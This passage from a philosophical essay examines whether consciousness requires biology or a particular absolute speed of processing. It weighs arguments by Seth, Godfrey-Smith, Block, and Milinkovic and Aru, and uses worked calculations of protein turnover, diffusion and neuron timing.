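Self-maintenance can go on only if repair keeps pace with decay. Take one protein that a cell needs. Let *N* be the number of working copies, *P* the number of new copies the cell makes per hour, and λ the fraction of copies that break down per hour. Then

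d*N*/d*t* = *P* − λ*N*.

The number stops changing when production equals loss, which gives a steady state of

*N*\* = *P*/λ.

If the cell makes 100 copies an hour and loses 2 per cent of them an hour, it settles at 100/0.02 = 5,000 copies. Each copy lasts 50 hours on average. Now multiply both rates by *k*:

d*N*/d*t* = *kP* − *k*λ*N*, so *N*\* = *kP*/*k*λ = *P*/λ.

With *k* = 1,000, the cell makes 100,000 copies an hour and each lasts about three minutes, but the cell still settles at 5,000 copies. A real cell has thousands of proteins that help make and destroy one another, so *P* and λ won't be constants. The result still holds for all of them together, as long as every rate is multiplied by the same factor.

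Changing only one rate is a different matter. Suppose the cell dies if it has fewer than 4,000 copies. If production halves, the steady state falls to 2,500 and the cell dies. If production stops altogether, the number falls as

*N* = 5,000 · *e*^(−0.02*t*)

and reaches 4,000 after about 11 hours. This cell therefore has a deadline that a biologist could measure with a clock. In the sped-up cell, the deadline is 40 seconds. In both cells, it is about 22 per cent of the protein's average lifetime.

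A defender of the absolute-rate claim could reply that chemistry and temperature largely fix λ, the rate at which human proteins break down. The cell in the example therefore has to make at least 80 copies an hour, which is an absolute rate. There are upper limits too. If production alone rose a thousandfold, the cell would head for five million copies, too many for it to function. A resting human gives off about 100 watts of heat, and if metabolism alone ran a thousand times faster, the body would have to shed about 100 kilowatts through the same skin.

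These limits are real, but each depends on how one rate compares with another, either production with breakdown or heating with cooling. They have fixed values only because human tissue fixes one of the two rates. Seth allows that life might not be carbon-based, and the parts of a different kind of organism might last ten times as long as ours or a tenth as long. Its repairs could then be correspondingly slower or faster.

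Someone could still claim that experience needs proteins that last 50 hours, but self-maintenance wouldn't support that claim, because the cell whose proteins last three minutes maintains itself equally well.

Seth does study rates in other work. LSE's *New paper explores how animals experience time* (2026) describes a framework by Ishan Singhal, Jonathan Birch and Seth for studying how often an animal's moment of experience updates. Two animals might have different update rates and both be conscious, so finding those rates wouldn't by itself show that experience needs a minimum speed.

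### Spikes that may protect the neuron

Seth's most specific evidence that signalling and self-maintenance are inseparable comes from *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis* (Chintaluri and Vogels, 2023). The paper sets out to explain why neurons fire without input, even though every spike uses energy.

Their explanation starts in the mitochondria, which make most of a cell's ATP. Mitochondria pass electrons along a chain of proteins and use the energy to pump protons across a membrane. The protons flow back through an enzyme that makes ATP from ADP, the molecule left over when the cell uses ATP. A neuron that uses little energy produces little ADP, so the enzyme nearly stalls. Electrons then back up along the chain, and some escape and form reactive oxygen species, which damage the cell. Very heavy energy use also releases more reactive oxygen species, so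 the damage is lowest at intermediate levels of energy use.

Neurons may be especially at risk during quiet periods, because they have to be ready for sudden bursts of input and aren't known to keep long-term energy reserves. A spike could help because the cell's pumps then use ATP to restore the ion gradients, which produces ADP and restarts the enzyme. Chintaluri and Vogels propose that some apparently pointless spikes serve to use up surplus energy.

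In one of their models, the neuron tracks a signal that combines its level of reactive oxygen species with how far its ATP is above or below the ideal level. The neuron fires without input when the signal rises above one threshold, and stops firing, even if input arrives, when the signal falls below another. Single spikes at a low rate are enough if each spike uses a lot of energy, but the neuron needs several if each uses little.

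Chintaluri and Vogels used models to explore the hypothesis that neurons fire to clear waste products, and they listed predictions that could prove it wrong. Other kinds of cell release more reactive oxygen species when they use little ATP, but by their own account nobody had observed this in neurons. Seth therefore overstates their work when he writes in his essay that they "found" neurons that apparently fire for this reason.

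If the hypothesis is right, a spike both sends a message and protects the cell that sends it. Seth infers that a perfect silicon replacement for such a neuron would need a silicon-based metabolism. But the model generates protective spikes from a few variables that represent ATP and reactive oxygen species. A chip could track the same variables and fire at the same moments without having a cell to protect. So the hypothesis implies that neurons are harder to copy, because a copy would have to account for their metabolic state, but not that the copy would need a metabolism. Someone who thinks the chip would lack experience still needs the process claim to support that view.

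The hypothesis doesn't require a particular firing rate either. As a rough estimate, if a neuron has to burn a surplus of *S* units of ATP per second and each spike burns *Q* units, it needs *S*/*Q* spikes per second. In a neuron uniformly sped up by a factor of *k*, the surplus builds up *k* times faster and the neuron fires *k* times as often, with each spike still burning *Q* units.

### Is self-maintenance necessary, and is it unique to life?

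The philosopher Leonard Dung reduces Seth's case to two premises: only living systems can have some feature, and consciousness requires it. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* agrees with Dung that Seth gives no reason to believe the second premise. It also quotes Matthias Michel, who notes that sponges, bacteria and yeast minimise free energy too, and that people keep digesting and breathing under general anaesthesia. Michel concludes that we have no reason to link consciousness to autopoiesis, and some reason not to.

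Michel's examples show that self-maintenance isn't enough for consciousness, but Seth never claimed that it was. A necessary condition for consciousness can also be present in unconscious states. For example, human brains need oxygen to be conscious, but they also use it in dreamless sleep.

Seth still needs a positive reason to think that self-maintenance is necessary for consciousness. In *Is biology necessary for consciousness?*, David Reichert (2025) doesn't think that Seth has made a conclusive case, and he asks why the differences between biology and computers should matter. One of Seth's reasons is that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. But all of those things are also carbon-based, and Seth doesn't think that carbon is required. They also all run on chemistry with broadly similar speeds, so if the correlation with life were enough to make life necessary, a similar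 argument would make those speeds necessary. To require life but not carbon or those speeds, Seth has to rely on his explanation of how self-maintenance shapes experience. That explanation is most convincing for emotions and moods, and it is much less clear why a system without a body to regulate couldn't have other kinds of experience.

The first premise is doubtful too. In a reply summarised in the same essay, Schwitzgebel argues that a robot could be autopoietic and that desktop computers arguably already are. Seth grants that a robot could regulate its energy and protect its structure, but denies that this would be autopoiesis, because the robot wouldn't produce its own parts. This objection would be harder to make against a robot that did.

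In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Johannes Kleiner thinks that many of the features on Seth's list may be unique to living things only for now. Engineers already use predictive processing and the free energy principle to design AI systems, and some brain-inspired chips work in continuous time with finely tuned timing. If self-maintenance is useful, engineers may build that too. Kleiner concludes that biological naturalists face a dilemma. They can choose a definite feature and risk having to count some future machine as alive, or they can keep switching to features that machines don't yet have.

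Seth could accept the first option, because he already says that a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense. His reply to the commentators is titled *The Stuff Matters: Consciousness, computation, and biology*. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) take a similar view in *From Maps to Metabolism*. They hold that consciousness depends on "metabolically grounded physical dynamics" and not on abstract computation, but they also don't rule out artificial consciousness.

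Kleiner's own solution is to define biological naturalism without mentioning life. Early functionalists described minds with machine tables, and he generalises this to any mathematical description. In the resulting form of functionalism, every organism that can feel pain fits a certain kind of description, and that description determines which sensory inputs cause pain. He defines biological naturalism as the view that no such description exists.

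On Kleiner's definition, the absolute-rate claim is compatible with functionalism, because equations can include rates in seconds as well as ratios. A theory would count as functionalist if every creature capable of pain satisfied its equations, including the required speeds, and those equations determined when the creature was in pain. A biological naturalist in Kleiner's sense could still think that speed matters, but would have to deny that any set of equations, with or without speeds, captures what conscious creatures have in common.

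## Godfrey-Smith: molecular motion, fine timing and brain-wide rhythms

On Kleiner's definition, nobody can be both a biological naturalist and a functionalist. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith is hard to classify on this definition, because he gives functionalist reasons for thinking that biology matters to experience. He argues in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016) that we have no reason to expect an ordinary computer to have experience like ours, because it does different things from a brain.

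Whether two systems do the same things depends on how finely we describe them. A robot and a person might both perceive, learn and decide. Searle would say that the robot only simulates these abilities, but Godfrey-Smith accepts that it could really have them. The person's cells also maintain themselves, control their boundaries, exchange chemical signals and change slightly with every use. Many functionalists treat these activities as details of how the brain does its job, but Godfrey-Smith thinks they matter to experience. A process's speed is also a fine detail of what a system does, so his view could include a speed requirement.

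### The molecular storm

Metabolism takes place in water at the scale of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). At that scale, unlike in a familiar machine, everything moves all the time without outside power. Water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second, with much more force than the larger molecule can exert. The biophysicist Peter Hoffmann calls this a molecular storm.

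A cell gets work done by biasing the random motion of its molecules. For example, a molecule that stepped at random along a track, forwards 51 per cent of the time and backwards 49 per cent, would gain 0.02 steps per move on average, so it would need about 50,000 moves to advance 1,000 steps. Nearly all of the moves would cancel out, but the molecule would reliably get there.

Godfrey-Smith uses the molecular storm inside cells to answer an argument against materialism that the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz made in 1714. Leibniz asked readers to imagine a thinking machine enlarged in proportion until they could walk into it as into a mill. They would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explained perception. Godfrey-Smith replies that the inside of a cell is nothing like a mill, so intuitions about mills are a poor guide to what a cell can produce. This removes one reason to doubt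 that matter can have experience, but it doesn't show that experience requires such a storm.

He also asks how easily metabolism could have worked differently. At the nanometre scale, chemical, electrical and kinetic energy readily turn into one another, and Hoffmann argues that molecular devices can run by themselves only at this scale. Godfrey-Smith concludes that life would have been very unlikely to arise at any other scale. He leaves open whether engineers might later build systems that maintain themselves in another way.

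### How much faster molecules could move

If experience needs a molecular storm in water, it needs processes whose speed physics largely fixes. Nothing in Searle or Seth comes as close to a requirement in seconds. Godfrey-Smith doesn't calculate how tight the limits are, but the calculation is short. For a roughly spherical molecule in a liquid, the diffusion coefficient is

*D* = *k*ʙ*T* / (6π*ηr*)

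where *k*ʙ is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvins, *η* is the viscosity of the liquid and *r* is the molecule's radius. A hotter molecule diffuses faster, and a thicker liquid or a larger radius slows it down. For a protein with a radius of 2.5 nanometres in water at body temperature,

*D* = (1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310) / (6π × 0.00069 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ square metres per second.

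The same protein at the two ends of water's liquid range, at ordinary pressure, gives these values:

| Water temperature | Viscosity (millipascal-seconds) | *D* (square metres per second) | Typical time to drift 1 micrometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 1.79 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 11 milliseconds |
| 37 °C | 0.69 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.8 milliseconds |
| 100 °C | 0.28 | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 milliseconds |

*D* rises only about ninefold between the freezing and boiling points of water. Most of the change comes from the viscosity, which falls by a factor of 6.4, while the absolute temperature rises by 37 per cent. The protein diffuses about three times more slowly in ice-cold water than at body temperature, and about three times faster in boiling water, though boiling would destroy most proteins.

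Other ways of speeding up diffusion are also limited. *D* doubles when a molecule's radius halves, but to diffuse a thousand times faster, a protein would need a radius of 0.0025 nanometres, about a twentieth of a hydrogen atom's. Shortening the distances works better because diffusion time grows with the square of distance, so a thousandfold speed-up needs distances only about 32 times shorter. But that would shrink the gap at a synapse from 20 nanometres to 0.6, about the width of two water molecules. A nerve ending 1 micrometre wide would shrink to 32 nanometres, narrower than one of the transmitter packets it normally holds.

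Slowing diffusion is much easier. Glycerol at room temperature is more than a thousand times as viscous as water, so a protein would diffuse through it more than a thousand times more slowly. Physics therefore sets a fairly firm upper limit on the speed of this kind of chemistry and a much looser lower limit.

An upper limit on speed isn't by itself a reason to think that experience depends on speed. In a uniformly sped-up brain, as in the sped-up water, each molecule's energy of motion rises by a factor of *k*², and so does *k*ʙ*T*. Viscosity, measured in kilograms per metre per second, rises by a factor of *k*. The formula then makes *D* larger by a factor of *k*²/*k* = *k*, as a uniform speed-up requires.

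Making everything a thousand times faster changes only the pace of the molecular storm. At body temperature, the protein takes about 1.5 microseconds to drift 20 nanometres. If water molecules hit it a trillion times a second, that is about 1.5 million hits. In the faster case, the drift takes 1.5 nanoseconds at a quadrillion hits a second, which is still about 1.5 million hits. Godfrey-Smith gives no reason why the faster storm would do less for experience. His argument supports the process claim, and the speed is a by-product of the process under our physics.

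Speed could still be useful as evidence. A machine that runs a thousand times faster than a brain can't be relying on proteins drifting through water over the same distances. So if Godfrey-Smith is right about metabolism, an accelerated analog circuit's speed is a sign that it lacks the right kind of process, even though the speed itself isn't a problem.

The molecular storm also sets time limits for simple organisms. Godfrey-Smith describes how the bacterium *E. coli* finds food by comparing the chemicals it senses now with those it sensed a few seconds ago. It keeps swimming straight if conditions are improving, and tumbles and sets off in a random direction if they are getting worse. Collisions with water molecules turn the cell off course within about ten seconds, so a comparison over several minutes would be little use for judging the direction it was swimming in. Although this limit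 is measured in seconds, it depends on how long the cell's memory lasts relative to how quickly the water turns it. If both processes ran *k* times faster, the bacterium would find food just as well.

### Brownian computers and the modules of metabolism

In a Brownian computer, an idea developed by the physicist Charles Bennett, random collisions knock molecular parts forwards and backwards through the steps of a computation, and a small supply of energy biases them forwards. In *Minds, machines, and molecules*, Brunet and Halina (2020) argue that such machines resemble metabolism in scale, randomness and the presence of water, and could serve as the basis for AI. They conclude that molecular computers are candidates for sentience by Godfrey-Smith's own criteria.

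This is a good objection to any view on which molecular motion alone makes the difference. Godfrey-Smith could reply that he distinguishes logical operations that help to keep a cell going from those with no metabolic purpose. A Brownian computer that factored large numbers wouldn't be maintaining itself. But this reply relies on self-maintenance instead of molecular motion, and self-maintenance can run at any speed as long as repair keeps pace with decay. He has also since allowed that a conscious artificial system might not have to be alive, which makes the reply harder for him to use.

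A Brownian computer made of protein-sized molecules in water would have the same speed limits as a cell. If someone thought this computer could be conscious but an accelerated analog circuit could not, their reason might therefore be either the process or the speed. Only the case of the uniformly sped-up brain distinguishes between these two reasons.

Godfrey-Smith wanted to make sense of how physical processes give rise to living activity, how living activity gives rise to simple forms of cognition, and how cognition in a metabolising body gives rise to experience. In *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, the philosopher Alex Rosenberg (2018) argues that Godfrey-Smith fails at all three, largely because of the nature of metabolism and its division into modules. Modules would be a problem because Godfrey-Smith relies on metabolism and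 information processing being hard to separate. If metabolism came in self-contained units, an engineer might be able to replace some of them without disturbing the brain's signalling.

Godfrey-Smith's best example of the two mixing is nitric oxide, a small molecule that diffuses through brain tissue and affects how synapses change. Neurons, blood vessels and glia (the brain's supporting cells) all release it and take it up. A clean division is therefore unlikely, at least in this case, though one example can't show how modular metabolism is as a whole.

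Even where signalling and metabolism mix, the mixing depends on relative speeds. If a nitric oxide molecule lasts for a time *τ* before removal, it typically spreads about √(2*Dτ*) along any one direction, where *D* is its diffusion coefficient. Removing it a hundred times faster, with *D* unchanged, cuts that distance to a tenth, so the signal reaches far fewer cells. If diffusion and removal both run *k* times faster, *D* is multiplied by *k* and *τ* is divided by *k*, so the distance stays the same.

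### A millisecond here or there

In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, a talk for New York University, Godfrey-Smith (2023) uses timing to argue that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate of a brain doesn't make sense. Functionalists often imagine such a duplicate, a system built from other materials that does everything the brain does. Godfrey-Smith credits the philosopher Rosa Cao with first making him doubt that biological details were irrelevant.

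Suppose that a process takes a millisecond longer in the copy, or that two parallel processes are slightly less well synchronised. Godfrey-Smith thinks the question of how accurate the timing must be for a perfect copy is ill-posed, because functional likeness comes in degrees. Two systems that match in a coarse description may differ in a finer one. Functionalists could overlook this because their machine tables left out durations. Godfrey-Smith notes that Microsoft Word runs on different computers at different speeds.

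David Chalmers, a leading defender of the view that experience depends on functional organisation, wrote in *Reality+* that a perfect simulation would include any physical process that makes a difference to how the brain functions. Godfrey-Smith answers that an extra millisecond is a difference, though a tiny one. This matters for the neural replacement argument, the argument that experience would stay the same if neurons were swapped one by one for artificial parts that do the same job. Godfrey-Smith expects the parts to behave slightly differently from the neurons and the differences to accumulate.

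Chalmers replied at the talk with an argument he had already made in his book *The Conscious Mind*. Neurons are noisy, so the result of a brain's operation falls within a range. A copy whose result falls within that range has done something the brain might have done anyway. Chalmers concludes that "a close approximation is as good as the real thing" for duplicating our cognitive abilities.

Some invented numbers show what the reply needs. Let a neuron respond to its input after 10 milliseconds on average, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1 millisecond. An artificial neuron that always takes 10.3 milliseconds is well inside the band. Now connect 100 of them in a chain, each one triggering the next. The real chain takes 1,000 milliseconds on average. Its random errors partly cancel, so their standard deviation grows only to

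1 × √100 = 10 milliseconds.

The artificial chain takes 1,030 milliseconds, three standard deviations longer than the real chain's average. The real chain would rarely take that long, even though each artificial neuron's delay is within its band. Chalmers could avoid this by giving the artificial neurons random delays with the same average and spread as the real ones, so that the two chains would match in the same way.

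Godfrey-Smith answers that the average and spread themselves change. Neurons are altered by their normal operation, and they don't respond to the same stimulus twice in the same way. In effect, the rules the copy has to follow keep changing, partly under the influence of the rest of the body. Small differences now affect what the neurons become later, so comparing single operations misses how the effects compound. He treats the noise as one more functional difference between living and artificial systems, and sees no reason to relax the standard because of it.

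This shows that a copy would have to reproduce how neurons change as well as how they respond. But a difference between the copy's history and the original's doesn't by itself show that the copy is missing anything. If someone could restart a living brain twice from exactly the same state, noise would make the two histories diverge, and nobody would conclude that one of them lacked experience. So a version of Chalmers's reply still holds, in which the copy needs to follow a history that the brain could have followed, with about the same probability.

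Godfrey-Smith says the timing argument means we don't have to accept that materials are irrelevant, but it doesn't show that biological details matter. It leaves open the possibility that a computer of present-day design could reproduce everything that matters much.

On speed, Godfrey-Smith's examples mostly support the relative-rate claim. Whether two processes happen together or one lags behind depends on their relative timing. A uniform speed-up keeps simultaneous events simultaneous and shortens every lag in proportion. It does change the total time processes take, which he also lists as relevant to function, but only someone with a clock outside the sped-up world would notice.

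He goes further in one remark, saying that if a process underlying an experience lasts a millisecond longer in the copy, the experience differs too. This is close to an absolute-rate claim, since by the same reasoning an hour-long headache would last only 3.6 seconds in a brain running a thousand times faster. But an experience can last longer by an outside clock without feeling different or seeming longer to the person who has it. The remark therefore supports the absolute-rate claim only in the weak sense that faster brains have briefer experiences.

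### Rhythms and attention in fruit flies

Godfrey-Smith's positive proposal is about nervous systems. Neurons send signals to specific other neurons across synapses, but they also take part in large-scale electrical rhythms, which scalp electrodes detect as brain waves. Part of this activity comes from ion movements too weak to trigger a spike. He conjectures that experience depends on the combination of targeted signals and diffuse rhythms.

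He thinks this would explain why experience at any moment has many parts but is unified. A person reading on a train attends to the page, but the noise of the carriage, the feel of the seat, tiredness and mood also contribute to what the moment is like. If one brain-wide pattern underlies experience and every sense disturbs it, these things would naturally blend. This is suggestive, but plenty of physical systems, such as the surface of a pond in the rain, have global patterns that many influences disturb.

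His evidence comes partly from fruit flies, whose brains have about 200,000 neurons. Bruno van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan (2003) moved a shape through a fly's field of view while recording the electrical activity of its brain. They found a response at 20 to 30 hertz (cycles per second) and a slower wave. Reward and the object's shape affected only the faster response, while the object's brightness relative to its background affected only the slower wave. In a sleep-like state, only the faster response was much weaker. The faster rhythm therefore seemed to be associated with attention to objects.

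A later experiment measured which object the rhythm was following. In *Oscillations in the central brain of Drosophila are phase locked to attended visual features* (2020), Grabowska, Jeans and colleagues recorded from the central complex, a structure that flies use for navigation and decisions. They tethered each fly inside a wraparound screen, and the fly showed that it was attending to an object by trying to walk towards it, according to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Fruit fly offers new insights into attention and sleep* (2020). The flies preferred large objects and tended to avoid small ones.

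Each object flickered at its own rate, which appeared in the fly's brain activity and served as a tag for that object. When a fly attended to an object, the signal at that object's flicker rate grew stronger. The researchers then made a small object attractive by using light to switch on a reward circuit in the fly's brain, and the fly's attention shifted to that object.

The 20 to 30 hertz rhythm became stronger with attention and phase-locked to the attended object's flicker, meaning that the two kept a constant relation in time. For example, if the object flickered 8 times a second and the rhythm ran at 24 hertz, every third peak might come just as the object lit up. When the reward circuit made the small object more interesting, the rhythm locked to that object instead.

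These experiments on attention are well designed, but showing that a fly attends to an object falls well short of showing that it experiences the object. *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals*, a 2022 review, accepts that the flies may have experienced the objects, but warns that the rhythm might reflect an automatic, evolved sorting of stimuli into good and bad. There is some evidence against a fixed sorting, since flies will briefly turn towards an object they would normally avoid if it is new to them (Van De Poll and van Swinderen, 2021, *Balancing Prediction and Surprise*). But interest in new things could also be automatic. The experimenters also changed what the fly attended to and observed that the rhythm changed in response, so they didn't test whether changing the rhythm would change the fly's attention, let alone its experience.

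The philosopher Ned Block, who has his own proposal about electrical and chemical signalling, put a different objection to Godfrey-Smith. Electric lights and similar sources constantly expose us to flicker at various frequencies, which might affect the brain's rhythms. If those rhythms mattered so much to experience, flicker should have obvious effects on it. In the talk, Godfrey-Smith replied only that this was a good question.

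Part of the answer may be that lamps on mains electricity typically flicker 100 or 120 times a second, well above the rhythms in the fly experiments. Slower flicker does affect people. At around 10 flashes a second, many see moving patterns and colours through closed eyelids, and 15 to 25 flashes a second can trigger seizures in a small minority. Another part may be that people rarely attend to their lamps, since the rhythm in the fly experiments locked to whichever flickering object the fly was attending to. These points make Block's objection weaker than it first looks, but they don't show that the rhythms produce experience, because flicker also changes which neurons fire and when.

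The institute notes that the human brain uses a range similar to the flies' 20 to 30 hertz when it attends to objects. Brains of such different sizes could share a frequency because experience requires that absolute rate, but a simpler explanation is that flies and humans inherited similar ion channels and transmitters, which work at similar speeds. The match is also loose, since the 2022 review compares the flies' rhythm with the faster human gamma band, and Crick's hypothesis concerned 40 hertz.

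If everything in the fly and its world ran a thousand times faster, the 24 hertz rhythm would run at 24,000 hertz and the 8 hertz flicker at 8,000, and every third peak would still come as the object lit up. The experiments link attention to this locking and to the rhythm's strength, so they fit the relative-rate claim at least as well as the absolute-rate claim. Godfrey-Smith also makes a process claim. He says that an artificial system would need to have such large-scale patterns physically, and that modelling them in software wouldn't be enough, but he doesn't say how fast the patterns would have to be.

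## Electrochemical signalling and continuous brain dynamics

Ned Block, who raised the objection about flickering lights, also thinks biology may matter to experience. He attributes this to how neurons pass signals to each other rather than to brain-wide rhythms. Other researchers point to the brain's mix of spikes and continuous fields, or to the flow of ions through cell membranes. Biologists have measured the speed of most of these processes, so anyone who ties experience to one of them could also say how fast that process has to be.

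### Roles and realizers

In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), Block separates a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realizer, the physical mechanism that carries it out. Fragility is a role, because a fragile thing breaks when something hits it. Its realizer is disordered molecules in glass and tiny cracks in cast iron. A computation is also a role. Block explained in an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll that transistors, relays or gears can all carry out the same addition.

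Computational functionalists think that any realizer of the right computation is enough for consciousness. Block suggests that consciousness may need particular realizers, which he calls subcomputational because they lie below the level of the computation. An obvious reply is that every realizer has parts with roles of their own, so it might itself be a computation at a lower level. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block answers that the lower levels must eventually include something that isn't a computation, unless the physical world itself consists of information.

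Unlike Seth, Block cares about the mechanism and not the material. Human neurons use potassium, calcium and other ions, but he accepts that different ions, and perhaps even some arrangement of silicon, might do the same job. Lithium ions diffuse through water about half as fast as potassium ions, so a brain that used lithium in place of potassium would probably run at a different speed. If Block would count that brain as having the same mechanism, he can't also require every step to take exactly as long as it does in a human.

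He compares consciousness to freezing, in which a liquid turns into a crystalline solid. A computer can simulate freezing without anything in it freezing. Freezing also shows how speed can matter to a physical process. Water normally freezes into ice, but a droplet cooled by millions of degrees a second turns into a glass, because its molecules have no time to line up into crystals. If the molecules moved a thousand times faster, the droplet would have to cool a thousand times faster to form a glass.

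Carroll suggested that cells experience the passage of time and language models don't, and Block agreed that conscious experience is "intrinsically temporal". But neither mentioned how fast it must happen, and an experience can take time without needing to take a particular amount.

Block doesn't claim strong evidence for his view. He thinks we can judge unfamiliar beings only by extrapolating from our own computations or from the mechanisms that implement them, and he gives each basis a 50 per cent chance of being right. A uniformly sped-up brain shares both with us, but an accelerated analog circuit shares our computations at most. On Block's odds, the circuit therefore has no better than an even chance of being conscious, whatever its speed.

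*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán et al., 2026) treats substrate-dependent views as limits on what can realise a function. Block could likewise add a speed limit to his list, but he would need a reason for it.

### From electrical to chemical and back

Block thinks the most promising mechanism is the alternation between electrical signals within neurons and chemical signals between them, though he calls the idea a speculation.

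Block's best evidence comes from comb jellies, soft-bodied sea animals that may belong to the oldest surviving branch of the animal family tree. During at least one stage of life, their nerve net works electrically throughout, with chemical synapses only where it meets sense organs and muscles. Block regards purely electrical nervous systems as an evolutionary dead end. The animals that most people consider plausible candidates for consciousness, from insects to mammals, all have electrochemical nervous systems.

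This is weak support. Block acknowledges that biologists still disagree about which animals came first. Comb jellies have also survived for more than 500 million years, so "dead end" can only mean that they didn't give rise to more complex animals. Even if electrical nervous systems do hold animals back, the reason could be that these systems are bad at learning.

Godfrey-Smith thinks a mixture of electrical and chemical signals may be almost inevitable once nervous systems become at all complicated. A nervous system that broadcast chemicals without any wiring would be slow. A small transmitter with a diffusion coefficient of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ square metres per second would take about 17 minutes to diffuse one millimetre. A nervous system with direct electrical connections between its cells would be very fast but hard to rewire through experience, whereas chemical synapses are easy to strengthen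 or weaken.

This doesn't refute Block's proposal, since whatever produces consciousness must have evolved somehow. Godfrey-Smith mainly objects that he can't see why the alternation should explain experience, when it looks like sensible design. Block has no answer yet. He has considered whether chemical synapses matter because they let neurons inhibit each other, but he admits electrical synapses can do that too. Learning is a better candidate, because in animals it seems to need chemical synapses. But plenty of machines learn, so a functionalist could accept that learning matters and still see no need for chemistry.

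Suppose Block is right about the alternation between electrical and chemical signalling. A spike travelling a millimetre at one metre per second takes a millisecond, and crossing a chemical synapse takes roughly another millisecond, mostly to release the transmitter. The signal is therefore electrical about half the time and chemical the rest. In a brain running a thousand times faster, each stage would last a microsecond, but the signal would still alternate as many times per thought. The accelerated circuit, by contrast, has no chemical stage, and slowing it down a thousandfold wouldn't add one. Block's proposal is about the process, and he doesn't specify a speed or a ratio for it.

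### Slow chemicals in real time

One of Block's earlier remarks sounds more like a claim about speed. He was replying to the philosopher Michael Tye, who had defended the neural replacement argument with silicon chips as the artificial parts. Block said that some of the ways neurons affect each other might be "difficult or impossible to simulate in real time in a small space". His examples included the slow spread of transmitters into the fluid around cells and the variety of molecules that pass through direct connections between neurons.

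A rough estimate shows what he was worried about. Suppose a chip has to track one transmitter as it spreads through a cube of tissue a tenth of a millimetre wide. Dividing the cube into compartments one micrometre wide gives a million of them. With the diffusion coefficient used above, a simple simulation becomes unstable unless each time step is shorter than

(10⁻⁶)² / (6 × 5 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.33 milliseconds.

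That means at least 3,000 steps a second for each of a million compartments, or three billion updates a second. A modern graphics processor can do this easily, but it is far too big to fit in a neuron's place.

The chip has to run in "real time" because it works among living neurons, which would get its signals late if it fell behind. In a brain running a thousand times faster, it would need three trillion updates a second. Block's remark is therefore about the chip's speed relative to the rest of the brain. He also set the difficulty aside and granted that the replacement might be possible. His main objection is that the argument begs the question, because unchanged behaviour doesn't prove unchanged experience.

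### Spikes within continuous fields

The neuroscientists Milinkovic and Aru, in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, accept that the brain computes but think its computation is inseparable from its physics. They published their case for this position, which they call biological computationalism, in 2026. New Savanna (2025) lists three features of brains that they rely on: discrete spikes occur within continuous chemical and electrical fields, processes at different scales are tightly linked, and limited energy shapes the computation.

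A spike is discrete because a neuron either fires or doesn't. But when it fires depends on quantities that vary continuously. In a standard simplified model, the voltage *V*, measured from its resting level, follows

*τ* d*V*/d*t* = −*V* + *RI*,

where *τ* is the membrane's time constant, *R* its resistance and *I* the input current. When *V* reaches a threshold *θ*, the neuron fires and *V* returns to zero. With a steady input, the time between spikes is

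*T* = *τ* ln[*RI* / (*RI* − *θ*)].

A neuron fires every 41.6 milliseconds if its time constant *τ* is 30 milliseconds, its threshold is 15 millivolts and its input would eventually raise the voltage by 20 millivolts. If the electric field of neighbouring cells adds half a millivolt, the interval shrinks to 39.5 milliseconds, so a weak continuous influence shortens the time between discrete spikes by about 5 per cent. If *τ* were a thousand times shorter, the intervals would be 41.6 and 39.5 microseconds, and the field would still shorten the interval by about 5 per cent.

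The idea that scales can't be separated resembles Seth's point that a neuron has no line between software and hardware, but it applies to the whole brain. Ion channels shape the activity of a cell, cells shape the activity of the network, and the network changes the fields and ion concentrations that act on the channels. In Milinkovic and Aru's view, the brain's algorithm can't be described at one level while ignoring the others.

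Two processes are easier to separate when one is much faster, because the faster one settles almost at once and the slower one responds only to the result. Sodium channels open with a time constant of about 0.13 milliseconds, some 230 times shorter than a membrane time constant of 30 milliseconds, so modellers often treat them as opening instantly. NMDA currents decay over 43 milliseconds, which is close to the membrane's time constant, so a model that treated them as instantaneous would be badly inaccurate. Inseparable timescales therefore give a biological naturalist a good reason to accept the relative-rate claim, but no reason to accept the absolute-rate claim, because speeding up the channels, currents and membrane equally would leave them just as hard to separate.

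According to Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism*, the two researchers regard this entanglement of levels as a way of saving energy. A brain without enough energy to keep its levels separate uses one physical process for several functions. An energy limit is a rate, but what matters is how it compares with the rate at which spikes use energy, just as a cell's rate of repair matters relative to its rate of decay.

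Milinkovic and Aru don't rule out conscious machines. Milinkovic told The Brighter Side of News (*Scientists rethink consciousness in the age of intelligent machines*) that scaling up current AI systems wouldn't make them conscious, and that synthetic consciousness, if it is possible, will need new kinds of hardware that compute through physical dynamics similar to a brain's.

It is difficult to say how similar to the brain another system must be. Milinkovic and Aru trace the brain's continuous computation to the fluid in which it happens. If the fluid matters only because it allows quantities to vary continuously, a solid circuit with continuous voltages could do as well. If the fluid itself matters, their claim is about the physical process, and the circuit fails no matter how closely its equations match the brain's. A system whose continuous dynamics ran a thousand times faster could satisfy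 either version if it kept the ratios between the brain's timescales and, on the second version, the fluid.

### Ions crossing the membrane

Norman Cook, Gil Carvalho and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2014 that sentience starts in single cells, with the ions that cross an excitable membrane. In *Oliver Sacks, Antonio Damasio and Others Debate Christof Koch*, Sacks, Damasio and colleagues defend the idea in an open letter to the neuroscientist Christof Koch. They doubt that metabolism or a boundary between cell and world can explain the origins of mind, because every living cell has both. Only some cells are also excitable, meaning they can sense and respond to a stimulus within several milliseconds.

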